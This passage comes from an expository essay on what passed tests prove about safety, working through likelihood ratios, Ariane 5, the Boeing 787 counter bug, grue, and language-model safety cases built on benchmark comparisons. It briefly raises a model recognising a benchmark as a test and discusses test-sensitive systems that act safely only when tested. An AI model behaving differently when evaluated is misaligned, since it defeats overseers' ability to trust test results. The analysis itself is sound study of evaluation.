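The philosopher Deborah Mayo looks at the test procedure instead. As Norton reports, she calls a test severe if a false hypothesis would be very unlikely to pass it. Replacing the bulb in a dead lamp is a severe test of the idea that the bulb had burnt out, because a new bulb would hardly ever fix a different defect. A severe test of the controller would probably expose the fault if the controller had it.

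The likelihood ratio for a pass uses the same probability. If a sound controller always passes and the test exposes a certain fault with probability d, then

likelihood ratio = 1 / (1 − d)

The table assumes that each test has a separate chance of exposing the fault.

| Chance that one test exposes the fault | Likelihood ratio of one pass | Passes needed for a ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | No number is enough |
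| 0.1% | 1.001 | About 3,000 |
| 50% | 2 | 5 |
| 95% | 20 | 1 |

Popper, Mayo and Bayesians agree that passing a test is no evidence against a fault the test could not have revealed. They also agree that one demanding test can replace thousands of easy ones, and the arithmetic is the same as for the rule of three.

Popper and the Bayesians disagree about whether passing a severe test makes a claim more probable. Popper measured a test's severity by comparing how probable the result is with the hypothesis and without it. Bayesians object that in Bayes' rule, the same comparison determines how far a result raises a hypothesis's probability, so any claim with a prior above zero becomes more probable when it passes a severe test. Popper avoided this by giving universal laws a probability of zero, but that doesn't cover a claim about the controller's next 20 demands, which is not a universal law.

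The philosopher Wesley Salmon raised a more practical objection. If corroboration implies nothing about the future, a technician has no reason to stand beside a reactor with a well-tested controller rather than an untested one. Popper replied that it is rational to act on the best-tested theory because nothing better is available. But this does not explain why being well tested makes a theory better for the purpose, unless past tests are some guide to future behaviour. For safety, the objection seems decisive. Popper's warning about passes that carried no risk still holds, because the likelihood ratio also discounts them.

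Mayo's severity and the likelihood ratio can also rank tests differently. Suppose only 10% of sound controllers and 1% of faulty ones pass a harsh test. The test has a 99% chance of exposing a fault, but a pass favours a sound controller by a factor of only 10. A gentler test, which every sound controller and 5% of faulty ones pass, has only a 95% chance of exposing a fault, but a pass favours a sound controller by a factor of 20.

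Critics such as Colin Howson object that severity leaves out the prior probability of a fault. Suppose 99% of a batch of controllers are faulty and an inspector gives one the gentler test. If it passes, there is still about an 83% chance that it is faulty. Mayo replies that the share of faulty units in a batch does not measure how well the test probed this unit. A buyer deciding whether to install the controller should still use the batch figure. But a new design may have no comparable batch, and the chance that the test would have exposed the fault may then be the only figure anyone can defend.

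A test is severe only with respect to particular faults. Cutting the power to the pressure gauge may reveal at once that the program mishandles a missing signal but reveal nothing about the relay. Testers therefore need some idea of where faults are likely. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, point out that software errors often occur at the limits of an allowed range, so testers choose values there. Faults also cluster in certain components. In a numerical library that Tim Hopkins and Les Hatton studied, typically about 80% of the components had no known defect. An engineer who finds one fault in a component should therefore test that component harder, even after repairing it.

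### A thousand repeats and a thousand different tests

Suppose that there are 20 kinds of pressure rise, and that the suspected fault makes the program miss every rise of one kind. The engineer thinks each kind is equally likely to be the one missed. One pass with a slow, steady rise favours a sound program by a factor of 20/19, or about 1.05. Since the program follows fixed rules, repeating the same test 999 times adds nothing. Passes with ten different kinds of rise favour a sound program by a factor of 2, and passes with all 20 rule the fault out.

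If the suspected fault is a relay that sticks at random in one demand out of 100, whatever the signal, 1,000 repeats of one signal are as good as 1,000 different signals. If the relay passes every test, either series favours a sound relay over a faulty one by a factor of more than 23,000. Variety helps when a plausible rival hypothesis predicts that changing the conditions could change the result. Testing 1,000 signals that differ only in the fourth decimal place may amount to only one test of such a hypothesis.

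Variety has had the same role in physics. Early in the twentieth century, as Norton recounts, Jean Perrin showed that about a dozen different experimental methods gave roughly the same value for Avogadro's number, which determines the size of atoms. One method repeated a dozen times could have given the same wrong value each time, but a dozen different methods would be very unlikely to agree so closely if there were no atoms.

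Passes can also share a cause that has nothing to do with whether the controller is safe. Suppose ten laboratories test copies of the controller and all use the same recording of a pressure rise. The suspected design fault appears only if the signal contains a certain kind of electrical noise. There is a 5% chance that the recording lacks this noise, in which case even a faulty controller passes everywhere. If the noise is present, each laboratory still has a 10% chance of missing the fault, because it also depends on the room temperature. The probability that a faulty controller passes in k laboratories is then

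0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1^k

The table compares this with the case where each laboratory makes its own recording, and each recording has a separate 5% chance of lacking the noise. A sound controller always passes.

| Laboratories reporting a pass | Likelihood ratio, shared recording | Likelihood ratio, separate recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 16.8 | 48 |
| 3 | 19.6 | 328 |
| 10 | 20.0 | About 240 million |

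When the laboratories share a recording, the last seven together raise the ratio only from 19.6 to 20.0. One more pass with a new recording would raise it to about 138. The shared doubt limits the ratio however many passes are added, as it did with the judging program that might not detect failures.

The right-hand column is reliable only if the recordings fail independently, an assumption that is easy to believe and often wrong. Daniels and Tudor cite a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had separate teams write programs to the same requirements. The programs were individually very reliable, but they failed on the same tests much more often than independent programs would have, because the teams had found the same things difficult. Even so, Hatton later calculated from the same data that a majority vote among three versions improved reliability by a factor of five to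 nine.

### Reliability in an environment

A controller's operational profile is the mix of situations it meets in real use and how often each occurs. Suppose a controller misses one slow rise in 100,000 and one fast rise in ten. At a plant where one rise in 1,000 is fast, it fails about once in 9,100 demands. At a plant where one rise in five is fast, the same controller fails about once in 50 demands, roughly 180 times as often. Any statement of a controller's failure rate therefore needs to specify the plant.

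*Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* explains this with an urn of coloured balls. Each ball represents one run of a program and is numbered according to the input. It is white if the program responded correctly and black if it did not. If the program always starts from the same state, its response to a given input never changes, so balls with the same number always have the same colour. Chance determines only which numbers come up and how often. Drawing from the urn shows how reliable the program is for the mix of inputs that filled it. At a plant with a different mix, the urn would hold the same balls in different proportions, and perhaps some with numbers nobody has drawn before.

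The model also requires someone to record the colours correctly, which a judging program that misses failures would not do.

Daniels and Tudor doubt that software usually satisfies such a model. A program that mishandles 29 February could have started on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without a failure, and then failed on 29 February 2020. They also point out that a million copies running for one hour each add up to a million hours of evidence, but provide no evidence about the second hour. In their view, a reliability claim is valid only if the operational profile in service is identical to the one in the tests.

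That condition is stricter than necessary if the testers recorded which kind of case each test covered. They can then estimate a failure rate for each kind and weight it by how common that kind is at the new plant, as in the calculation above. But this works only if every kind of case appeared in the tests and the testers sorted the cases by a feature that affects the failure rate.

It also eases a conflict between representative tests and severe ones. If engineers copy the plant's mix of demands, in which fast rises are rare, 1,000 tests will include about one fast rise and have only about a 10% chance of revealing a failure. Thirty tests using only fast rises have a 96% chance. To match that with the plant's mix, the engineers would need almost 29,000 tests. However, three failures in those 30 tests would not show that the controller fails in a tenth of all demands at the plant.

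### Ariane 5

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) documents what happened when engineers carried proven software into new conditions. The European rocket Ariane 5 used an inertial reference system, a unit that measures the rocket's orientation and its movements in space. Its design, and especially its software, was practically the same as on the earlier Ariane 4, where it had worked. On 4 June 1996, Ariane 5 flew for the first time and broke up less than a minute after launch. The failure developed as follows:

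1. Part of the software aligned the unit before lift-off. On Ariane 4, it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight, so that engineers could quickly restart a countdown that had stopped in its last seconds. This had been useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need the feature, but its engineers kept it.
2. This software calculated a number related to horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit format, which cannot hold values above 32,767. On Ariane 4, the number could not reach the limit during those 40 seconds. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the number became too large.
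3. Nothing in the program protected this conversion, so the error shut down the unit's computer, as the specification required.
4. The backup unit had already shut down about 0.05 seconds earlier. It had identical hardware and software, and it failed for the same reason.
5. The main computer treated an error message from the failed unit as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket broke up about two seconds later.

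No Ariane 4 flight could have revealed this fault, because the software worked on that rocket's path whether or not it could handle a faster one. Each successful flight therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1 for this fault, and was no evidence that the software would avoid it on Ariane 5's path. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board suggested that the engineers had kept the unnecessary feature because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4. That argument was inductive, and it depended on the two rockets producing similar velocities.

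The equipment had passed its supplier's tests in environmental conditions harsher than any expected on Ariane 5. But nobody had tested it with the new rocket's countdown and flight path, which the project's partners had agreed to leave out of the specification. Engineers could have fed the unit simulated acceleration signals while a turntable imitated the rocket's rotation, and the Board concluded that this test would have exposed the fault. Simulations of whole flights did use the new path, but with software models in place of the real units. The project had originally planned to include the real units but dropped that plan in 1992, partly because people regarded them as already fully qualified.

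The Board accepted that the reasons for leaving out the real units were technically valid and that reviewers do not easily spot such errors, though the missing test looks obvious in hindsight. But analysts had examined the operation that failed, identified seven variables that might cause a conversion error, and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected because they believed that physical limits or a large margin would keep the values safe. The Board found no evidence that anyone had used flight-path data to check this.

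The second unit protected against a random hardware failure, which would probably have affected only one unit, but not against an error in the program both units ran. The Board criticised a belief within the project that software should be considered correct until it is shown to be at fault. It recommended assuming that software is faulty until the best available methods demonstrate that it is correct.

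### Matching the scores of earlier models

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It describes inductive reasoning in a safety case as generalising from evaluation results, such as test scores or user trials, to the system's overall safety. According to the paper, confidence in the conclusion depends on how representative the tests were and how much they covered, and induction cannot guarantee future behaviour.

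In one example of this reasoning, people have safely used the two previous versions of a language model for over a year. An updated version matches or exceeds their scores on safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method, and someone infers that it is safe too. In a second example, someone infers that a new model is safe because it does at least as well on the benchmarks as widely used models such as ChatGPT and Gemini.

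The inference is justified only if models with equal scores are about equally safe in use. Two safe predecessors with good scores are weak evidence for this, because an unsafe model might have scored just as well. Developers may train every model to do well on the same benchmarks before they release it.

Some invented figures show what a matching score can add. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the new model is as safe as its predecessors, a 10% chance that it has become less safe in a way the benchmark covers, and a 10% chance that it has become less safe in a way the benchmark does not cover.

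| Hypothesis about the new model | Before the benchmark | Chance of matching the old scores | After a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| As safe as its predecessors | 80% | 95% | 88% |
| Less safe, covered by the benchmark | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Less safe, not covered by the benchmark | 10% | 95% | 11% |

The match nearly rules out the problem that the benchmark covers, and a clear drop in the score would have been an important warning, so the comparison is worth making. But the problem outside the benchmark has become slightly more probable. Most of the 88% was already there before the comparison and came from the predecessors' record in use. How far that record carries over depends on whether the new model works in a similar way and whether people will use it for similar tasks.

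The second condition is hard to meet when a model is more capable than its predecessors. People may give it longer tasks, more tools and less supervision because it is better, and this changes its operational profile. The predecessors' safe year then resembles the Ariane 4 flights. Lee and colleagues themselves stress that a model's behaviour depends on its prompts, its tools and how people work with it, and that developers discover some capabilities only after training. A separate problem is that a model might recognise the benchmark as a test.

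The scenario with widely used models is weaker still, because wide use is evidence of safety only if someone was looking for failures and would have found them. In the studies they reviewed, Lee and colleagues found that researchers often compared a system with a baseline without reporting whether anyone had established that the baseline was safe. For a full safety case based on comparison, they ask developers to justify the baseline and to show that the tasks, data and conditions of use correspond between it and the system. Neither scenario includes these steps.

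Lee and colleagues' own case study shows how difficult even a careful comparison can be. In a pilot system for assessing government tenders, a language model replaced one of two human reviewers. Across 200 synthetic tenders, pairs of humans were inconsistent 3.0% of the time on average, compared with 2.8% for a human paired with the model. If these figures are shares of the tenders, the difference is less than half a tender. They measured consistency because nobody knew the correct scores, but a model that made the same mistakes as the human reviewers would also be consistent with them.

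Comparing each model only with the one before it can also hide a gradual decline. Suppose a developer accepts a new version if its failure rate is no more than 10% higher than its predecessor's. After ten versions, the failure rate could be 2.6 times the original, although every version passed its comparison. The developer can prevent this by also setting a fixed limit on the failure rate for every version.

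## When the object changes after the tests

A developer who compares each new model with the last one knows that something has changed, but many objects change without anyone replacing them. Relay contacts wear, counters fill up, and programs that learn change with the data they receive. The figures for an unbroken run of passes depend on the failure probability staying the same, so they don't apply to such objects.

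### A controller that can turn unsafe

Suppose that the shutdown controller starts out sound, and that at each use there is a probability h that it turns unsafe. From then on, it misses every demand. After 1,000 passes, the engineers know that this has not happened yet. The chance that the controller stays safe over the next m uses is

(1 − h)^m

The number of passes does not appear in this formula. If h is 0.001, the chance of 1,000 more safe uses is 37%, whether the controller has passed one test or a million. Engineers who already know h learn from the tests only that the controller is still sound today.

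A controller that fails at random in one demand out of 1,000 also has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 demands, so an unbroken run of passes cannot distinguish it from a controller that turns unsafe for good. They differ only after the first failure. Over the 1,000 demands following such a run, the randomly failing controller would miss one on average, while the other would miss about 368 on average if nobody noticed and replaced it.

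A changed controller might instead miss only some demands, and so can keep passing tests. If it misses one in 100 after the change, and h is still 0.001, the chance that it has already changed rises to about 10% during a long unbroken run of passes and stays there. Early passes don't lower this figure, because the controller could have changed since.

Usually nobody knows h, but if engineers can assume that it is constant, a long run without a change is evidence that it is small. Suppose that h is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.00001. Before any tests, the controller has a 68% chance of lasting 1,000 uses. After 1,000 passes, the smaller value is 73% likely, and the chance of lasting another 1,000 uses is 82%. If the engineers instead regard every value of h as equally likely, the rule of succession puts that second chance at 50%. They can also pool the records of identical controllers.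 If 200 of them have each completed 1,000 uses without a change, the rule gives any one of them a 99.5% chance of completing another 1,000.

Pooling works only if h does not depend on age, but wear makes h increase with age. Suppose that h is one in a million at the first use, grows steadily to one in 1,000 at the thousandth, and keeps growing at the same rate. A new controller has a 61% chance of lasting 1,000 uses, but one that has already lasted 1,000 has only a 22% chance of lasting 1,000 more. Each test shows that the relay still works but also wears it a little. Other products become more trustworthy with age for a while, because units with manufacturing defects tend to fail early.

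Tests are least informative when the object changes only under a condition that they never reached. The controller with the ten-bit counter handles 1,023 demands and then stops responding. Each earlier pass is equally likely with or without this fault, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Passes by other copies are no more informative if those copies also received no more than 1,023 demands.

### The Boeing 787's generator control units

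A US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) order (Federal Register, 2015) addresses a fault of this kind in the Boeing 787. A software counter in each generator control unit overflowed after 248 days of continuous power, which put the unit into a failsafe mode. If someone had switched on the four main units at the same time, all four would enter this mode together, in any phase of flight, and the aircraft would lose all its alternating-current power. The FAA warned that this could lead to loss of control of the aircraft.

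The order does not state the counter's size, but the figure fits a common design. A counter that goes up by one every hundredth of a second and overflows at 2^31 lasts 248.55 days.

If the operators of 1,000 aircraft switch off the power every 100 days, even decades of flights provide no evidence about day 249. Four units don't protect the aircraft either, because they run the same program and may have started counting together. Ariane 5's backup unit had the same weakness. Boeing found the overflow in laboratory testing. Engineers who suspect such a counter can check it without waiting eight months by setting it close to its limit and watching what happens.

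Before better software was available, the FAA told operators to switch off each aircraft's electrical power at least once every 120 days, which it expected to take one hour of labour. An operator who missed one switch-off would still reach the next, on day 240, before the counter overflowed. This rule kept the aircraft away from the condition that triggered the fault but left the faulty program unchanged. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) then required new software in all six control units of each affected aircraft. Operators could install a later version only if the FAA, or a Boeing organisation authorised to act on the FAA's behalf, had approved the version as a replacement.

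### Learning in service

Suppose the reactor's pressure must not exceed 65 bar. A new controller calculates the normal pressure by averaging recent readings and cuts the heating when the pressure rises 10 bar above normal. During the tests the normal pressure is 50 bar, so the controller acts at 60. Over the following year, deposits in a valve slowly raise the normal pressure to 58 bar, so the controller now acts only at 68. Nothing has broken and nobody has altered the program, but the tests covered only a threshold of 60.

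Engineers can switch off the learning before they test, so that the plant uses the same controller they tested. Or they can treat the learning rule as part of the object they are testing and run copies through simulated years of operation. They then have to predict what the controller will encounter, because the operational profile now affects how the controller changes as well as which demands it faces.

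### What a repair does to the record

Engineers expect a repair to help, but there is no limit to the harm a bad repair to a safety-critical program can do. A controller that misses one demand in 10,000 could miss all of them after a programmer corrects the original fault but mixes up two units of pressure in the process. It is therefore not good enough to keep the old test record and strike out only the failure that the repair dealt with. Littlewood and Strigini noted that most statistical models of debugging do something similar, because they assume that every repair works or average out the setbacks.

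A repaired program must therefore run for a long time without failing before engineers can be confident that it is even as reliable as it was before the last failure. Littlewood and Strigini also cited evidence that some large systems stop improving after a long history of repairs, when another repair is as likely to do harm as good.

Makers of mechanical products often build trust in small steps. They replace one weak part, show by testing that the new part is better, and leave the product in use long enough to gather a convincing record before changing anything else. Littlewood and Strigini thought this works only if the parts affect each other in simple, well-understood ways. Even in a mechanical structure, reinforcing one part can shift the strain to another part not designed to bear it. Such side effects are usually harder to foresee in software.

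A developer may reply that all of the team's earlier updates went well. This is another induction, with updates as the cases. Littlewood and Strigini applied Laplace's rule to the past successes of a development method. After nine successes in nine attempts, the rule gives a 91% chance that the tenth will succeed. That is modest support for a critical system. It also assumes that the tenth project resembles the other nine, and nobody has a convincing way to measure how similar two software projects are.

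### When the old version's record still counts

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts a record of past use only if the system and the conditions of use are identical. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, consider this too strict. A small change can ruin a system's reliability but rarely does, so the old record is still relevant evidence, though it is difficult to work out how much weaker it has become.

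They make the answer depend on how confident an assessor can be that the new version is no worse than the old one. Different facts justify different amounts of confidence:

- If engineers add an independent monitor that can also cut the heating, the new system should miss a demand only where the old one would have missed it too. It is then no worse, however good or bad the old one was.
- If they remove a known defect, the new version is probably better. The remaining doubt should reflect how often similar repairs have made things worse.
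- If they rebuild the system with better methods, it will usually be better too, but this particular product may be an unusually poor result of a good process, or the old one an unusually good result of a poor process.

Regulators have used similar ideas without the mathematics, and *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) mentions two examples. Under a simplified approval process of the US Food and Drug Administration, the maker of a new medical device had to show that it was "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. French railway law required that a change leave safety "globally at least equivalent". An assessor cannot work out from either phrase how many tests the new version still needs.

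In one example from Littlewood and colleagues, an assessor is 99% sure that the old version fails on at most one demand in 1,000, and 90% sure that the new version is no worse. The assessor must then be at least 89% sure that both statements are true, in which case the new version also fails on at most one demand in 1,000. In the worst case, the other 11% is the probability that the new version fails on every demand, which makes the chance of failure on the next demand 0.89 × 0.001 + 0.11 × 1, or about 11%.

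That figure is very high for a replacement that is probably an improvement, but a few tests of the new version bring it down quickly. The table compares it with the figure from Laplace's rule, which does not use data from the old version.

| Tests the new version has passed | Worst case, using the old record | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.51% | 8.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% | 0.0998% |
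| 10,000 | 0.100% | 0.010% |

The old record helps most at the start. A version that fails every time could not pass ten tests, and one that fails often would probably not pass them either. Later, the worst case stops improving at 0.1%, because the assessor has given no reason to think that either version fails less often than once in 1,000. If the assessor can also defend a 50% probability that the old version never fails, the worst case improves further and is below 0.004% after 10,000 passes.

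Littlewood and colleagues also warn against starting from the old version's probabilities when assessing the new one, even though this looks cautious if the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse. Suppose the old version was equally likely to fail once in ten demands or once in 1,000. If the same probabilities apply to the new version, 100 passes practically rule out the higher rate, and the chance of failure on the next demand falls to about 0.1%. But suppose the redesign reduced the higher rate to one in 100. The new version is then at least as good in either case, yet 100 passes leave a 29% chance that it fails at the higher rate, and its chance of failure on the next demand is about 0.36%. The same passes are weaker evidence against the higher rate because a failure rate of one in 100 is harder to detect than one in ten.

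### A driverless car in a new city

The object can also stay the same while its surroundings change. In an example from Salako and colleagues, a company has tested a driverless car in one city and wants to use it in another. It must be 95% confident that the car causes a fatal accident no more often than an average US driver, which they round to once in 100 million miles. Before any driving, the company is 90% confident for each city that the car meets a target 100 times stricter. Suppose it is also 95% confident that the car is no more dangerous in the new city than in the first.

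If the company ignores the first city, it needs 75.5 million miles without a death in the new one. The other figures in the table follow from Salako and colleagues' worst-case formula.

| Miles without a death in the first city | Miles without a death needed in the new city |
|---|---|
| Ignored | 75.5 million |
| 460 million | About 17 million |
| 10 billion | About 112 million |

A record of 460 million miles cuts the requirement by more than three quarters, but a much longer record raises it above the level for a company that ignores the first city. The company's assumptions leave a 5% chance that the car is more dangerous in the new city. In the least favourable case, this is the chance that the car is almost perfect in the first city and slightly worse than the permitted limit in the new one. A car that only just meets the company's target would probably have had a fatal accident in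 10 billion miles, so a record of that length without one makes it more probable that the car is the almost perfect one, which is too dangerous in the new city.

Such a car may not exist, but nothing the company has stated rules it out. To use even a very long record as evidence of safety in the second city, the company would have to explain what made the car safe in the first and show that this also holds in the second. Fog or unfamiliar road markings could matter more to the car's safety there than another billion miles driven in the first city.

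### Do findings about AI safety expire?

AI developers often change their models, and the tools and instructions around them, to make them more capable, so most findings about AI safety arguably hold only for a limited time. Safety researchers mostly work inductively. They test a model, attack it with hostile prompts or trace part of its internal workings, and then generalise to other prompts, later dates and new uses. Astronomers can generalise this way about planets because planets change little between observations. By the time researchers publish a result about AI safety, it may describe a model that few people still use. If AI systems take over more of the work of designing their successors, researchers may also lose track of how fast the systems are changing.

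Changes to a model after testing are a good reason to attach a version number to every safety claim, but a less convincing reason to dismiss the research in general. A finding about a particular model remains true of that model, and anyone who has kept a copy can check it again. Whether the finding applies to the next model depends on what produced the behaviour. A map of one component in a network may be useless after the next round of training, but a discovery about a common training method can remain useful across many models if developers keep using that method. Similarly, doctors learn a great deal from studying last year's influenza strains even though the viruses change from year to year.

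The switching model gives a rough idea of how long a finding stays true. If each new release has a 5% chance of making a finding false, the finding is more likely than not to be false after 14 releases. If the chance is 30%, two releases are enough. Nobody knows the real probabilities, which surely differ between kinds of finding, but researchers could estimate them by repeating old studies on new models and counting how many results still hold.

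### A claimed proof that lasting certification is impossible

A proof of safety that covered all future versions of a system would still hold when developers released the next one. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, claims that an algorithm can certify such lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing what it does. The paper defines an AGI as a system that can carry out any computation and rewrite its own program without restriction.

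The argument relies on a 1953 theorem by the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice. No algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Gumbau Mezquita applies this to the property of having the same safety status before and after an update. That step is sound, so for certain kinds of update, no single algorithm can determine for every program whether its safety status will stay the same.

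The paper then concludes that no algorithm can predict whether a program already known to be safe will still be safe after the update. This does not follow, and one of the paper's examples contradicts it. In the example, a program counts as safe if it produces an answer for every input, and the update deletes its answers to all inputs except one. No program is safe after this update, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is always right. No algorithm can determine, for every program in this example, whether it was safe before the update, but the conclusion is about programs already known to be safe.

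The claim that a system must stop changing is also false. Suppose each update raises a controller's version number by two and deletes its shutdown function if that number was odd. The update would make some safe controllers unsafe, as the paper's theorem requires. But a controller that starts at version 0 will always have an even number, so it will always keep its shutdown function. This one-sentence proof shows that the controller stays safe, even though its behaviour changes with every update because it reports a new version number.

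Rice's theorem rules out a checker that works for every possible program. Developers do not need one if they write programs whose important properties they can prove, and reject any update whose effects they cannot prove. They are a long way from being able to do this with the large neural networks behind today's chatbots, but Rice's theorem does not show that they never will.

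## When the object behaves differently because it is tested

A controller can fail in use even if nobody alters it after its tests, because the testing itself caused the safe behaviour. Suppose the relay sticks after a few months idle. Before each test, a technician switches it by hand a few times to check the wiring, which frees the contacts, and the relay then works in all 1,000 tests. In use, demands come months apart and nobody frees the contacts first, so the relay can stick when it is needed.

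A program can produce the same pattern. If it follows fixed rules, its response depends only on its inputs and stored data, so it can treat a test differently from real use only if some input differs. Many test benches do supply different inputs. The signal may be smoother than a real one, enter through a separate connector or arrive only on weekday mornings. An object is test-sensitive if it behaves safely in tests but would behave unsafely in use. The sticking relay is test-sensitive by accident, but a programmer could make a controller test-sensitive on purpose.

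### Jackson's lobsters

In his 1975 paper *Grue*, Frank Jackson used lobsters to explain when observed cases are no guide to unobserved ones. Someone who has seen lobsters only on plates has seen only red ones. This gives them no reason to expect red lobsters in the sea, because the ones on the plates would not have been red if nobody had cooked them. What they have seen is still good evidence that the next cooked lobster will be red.

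Schramm (2014), in *Evidence, Hypothesis, and Grue*, quotes the counterfactual condition, the general rule that Jackson drew from such cases. A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. Suppose that all the observed things of some kind have a property and also share a feature that the unobserved things lack. If people know that the observed things would not have had the property without the feature, then the observed things do not support the claim that the unobserved ones have the property.

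| Things | Property | Feature of the observed ones | Would they have the property without the feature? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobsters | Red | Cooked | No |
| Diamonds | Glint in the light | Polished | No |
| Emeralds | Green | Examined | Yes |
| Emeralds | Grue | Examined | No |
| Controller's responses | Safe | Tested | Depends on the controller |

The two rows about emeralds give Jackson's answer to Goodman. An examined green emerald would still have been green if nobody had examined it, but it would not have been grue, because an unexamined emerald is grue only if it is blue. The condition therefore excludes "grue" without Goodman's appeal to entrenchment.

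*Uma alternativa contrafactual ao paradoxo ‘grue’* (Arruda, 2022) quotes another of Jackson's examples, which comes close to a safety test. Physicists know that examining an elementary particle affects some of its properties. Jackson thought it absurd to conclude that unexamined particles have one of these properties just because all the examined ones do.

Jackson thought that whether people can project a property depends on how the observed cases came to have it. He did not think "examined" was a defective word. If someone draws balls from a barrel and looks at each one, every ball drawn has been examined, but this is no evidence that anyone has examined the balls still inside. Suppose instead that "examined" means that a ball carries somebody's fingerprints. If every ball so far already had fingerprints on it when it came out, it is reasonable to expect them on the next.

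Someone who believes that emeralds are grue can try to reverse the argument by claiming that an examined green emerald would have been blue if nobody had examined it. "Grue" would then meet the condition and "green" would not. The philosopher Adina Roskies objected that Jackson could not claim to know otherwise without assuming what was in dispute. Warren (2021), in *Gruesome Counterfactuals*, replies that the two sides now disagree about facts. Scientists have a well-supported account of nature in which a stone's colour does not depend on whether anyone looks at it, and people may use that account to judge a newly invented word.

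Christopher Dorst pressed the objection differently. Philosophers usually evaluate a counterfactual by considering the situation that includes the change it describes but is otherwise most similar to the real one. Someone who grew up with "grue" might agree with everyone else about the facts, but think that a situation in which the unexamined emerald is blue is more similar to the real one than a situation in which it is green. Warren answers that this person means something different by "similar" or "would", so the two sides don't actually disagree.

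Warren's reply to Roskies is convincing about emeralds because scientists know so much about colour, but it helps much less with a new device. The buyer of a controller wants to know whether it would have cut the heating if it had not been on the test bench, and the buyer cannot learn that from the passed tests. The buyer has to find out some other way, perhaps from a wiring diagram showing that test signals and real ones enter through the same connector. Jackson accepted that such knowledge has to come from outside the inference in question. According to Arruda, he left open how people can justify it, which leads back to Hume's problem.

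Schramm accepts the condition but complains that Jackson never explained why it matters. In his view, the condition is part of accepting an observation as evidence. Anyone who reports that an emerald is green means that it is green whether or not anyone is looking. Two people can therefore look at the same thing and disagree about what the evidence is. Schramm imagines a factory that accidentally makes green paint which will turn blue after ten years, and sells it as "guaranteed grue". A neighbour pays a great deal for a can and paints his fence, but Schramm suspects that it is ordinary green paint. They could both look at the green fence for most of the ten years without settling the matter, although a chemist could analyse the paint. Similarly, when an engineer and a suspicious inspector watch a controller pass its tests, the engineer thinks they have seen it act safely, while the inspector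 thinks they have seen it act safely on a test bench.

Philosophers have also differed over what to assume when it is unknown whether the shared feature matters. *The problem of grue* (Speaks 2008) describes a version that Mark Sainsbury considered, in which instances confirm a generalisation unless there is good reason to believe that they would have lacked the property without the feature. *Confirmation and the Nomological* (Jackson and Pargetter 1980), which revised the original account, requires a justified belief that the property does not depend on the feature. An engineer who has never thought about test-sensitivity may rely on her 1,000 passes under Sainsbury's version, but not under Jackson and Pargetter's. Sainsbury's version seems reasonable for a kettle, which has no obvious way to respond to a test as such. The stricter version is better for a device with a computer inside, especially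 if its maker gains a great deal from a pass.

### Three hypotheses about one controller

An engineer does not have to choose between ignoring test-sensitivity and assuming it. She can give it a prior probability. Suppose she considers three hypotheses about the shutdown controller:

- Sound: it handles every demand, in tests and in use. Prior 0.80.
- Plainly faulty: it misses one demand in 100 at random, in tests and in use alike. Prior 0.15.
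- Test-sensitive: it passes every test and misses every real demand. Prior 0.05.

A sound controller and a test-sensitive one are both certain to pass 1,000 tests. A plainly faulty one has a probability of 0.99^1,000, or about 0.000043, of passing them all. By Bayes' rule, she multiplies each prior by the matching probability, which gives 0.80 for sound, 0.0000065 for plainly faulty and 0.05 for test-sensitive. She then divides each product by their sum, about 0.85.

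| Tests passed | Sound | Plainly faulty | Test-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 15.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 81.2% | 13.8% | 5.1% |
| 100 | 88.4% | 6.1% | 5.5% |
| 1,000 | 94.1% | 0.0008% | 5.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 94.1% | Practically 0 | 5.9% |

The tests have almost ruled out the plain fault. They have also made test-sensitivity slightly more probable, because some of the probability that the plain fault lost has shifted to it. The odds of "sound" against "test-sensitive" are still 16 to 1, as they were before the first test. More passes of the same kind cannot change these odds, because each pass is equally likely under both hypotheses (a likelihood ratio of 1).

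For the next-case claim, passing the tests raises the chance that the controller passes its next test from 99.85% to almost 100%, but lowers the chance that it handles the next real demand from 94.85% to 94.12%. The second chance falls because the tests nearly rule out a plainly faulty controller, which would have handled 99% of real demands, and leave either a perfect controller or a useless one. This fall depends on the invented figures. If the plain fault caused a miss in one demand out of ten, the chance of handling the next real demand would rise instead, from 93.5% to 94.1%. In both cases it settles at 94.12%, however many more tests the controller passes.

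If the engineer needs 99% confidence, and her prior for a sound controller is still 0.80, she needs a reason to set her prior for test-sensitivity at no more than about 0.8%. Facts about the controller can supply one. If the engineers inject their signal at the pressure gauge itself, and nothing else in the controller's surroundings changes during a test, a program has very little information it could use to detect the test. A switch labelled "test mode" on the front panel would justify a higher prior for test-sensitivity.

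Disguising the tests would also help. Suppose a test-sensitive controller would mistake each disguised test for a real demand half the time, and would then miss it. Each pass has a likelihood ratio of 2, so five passes raise the odds in favour of a sound controller from 16 to 1 to 512 to 1, and the probability of test-sensitivity falls to about 0.2%. This assumes that each disguise works or fails independently. If the controller would recognise either all five tests or none, the five passes count as one, and the probability falls only to about 3%.

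### Volkswagen's diesel cars

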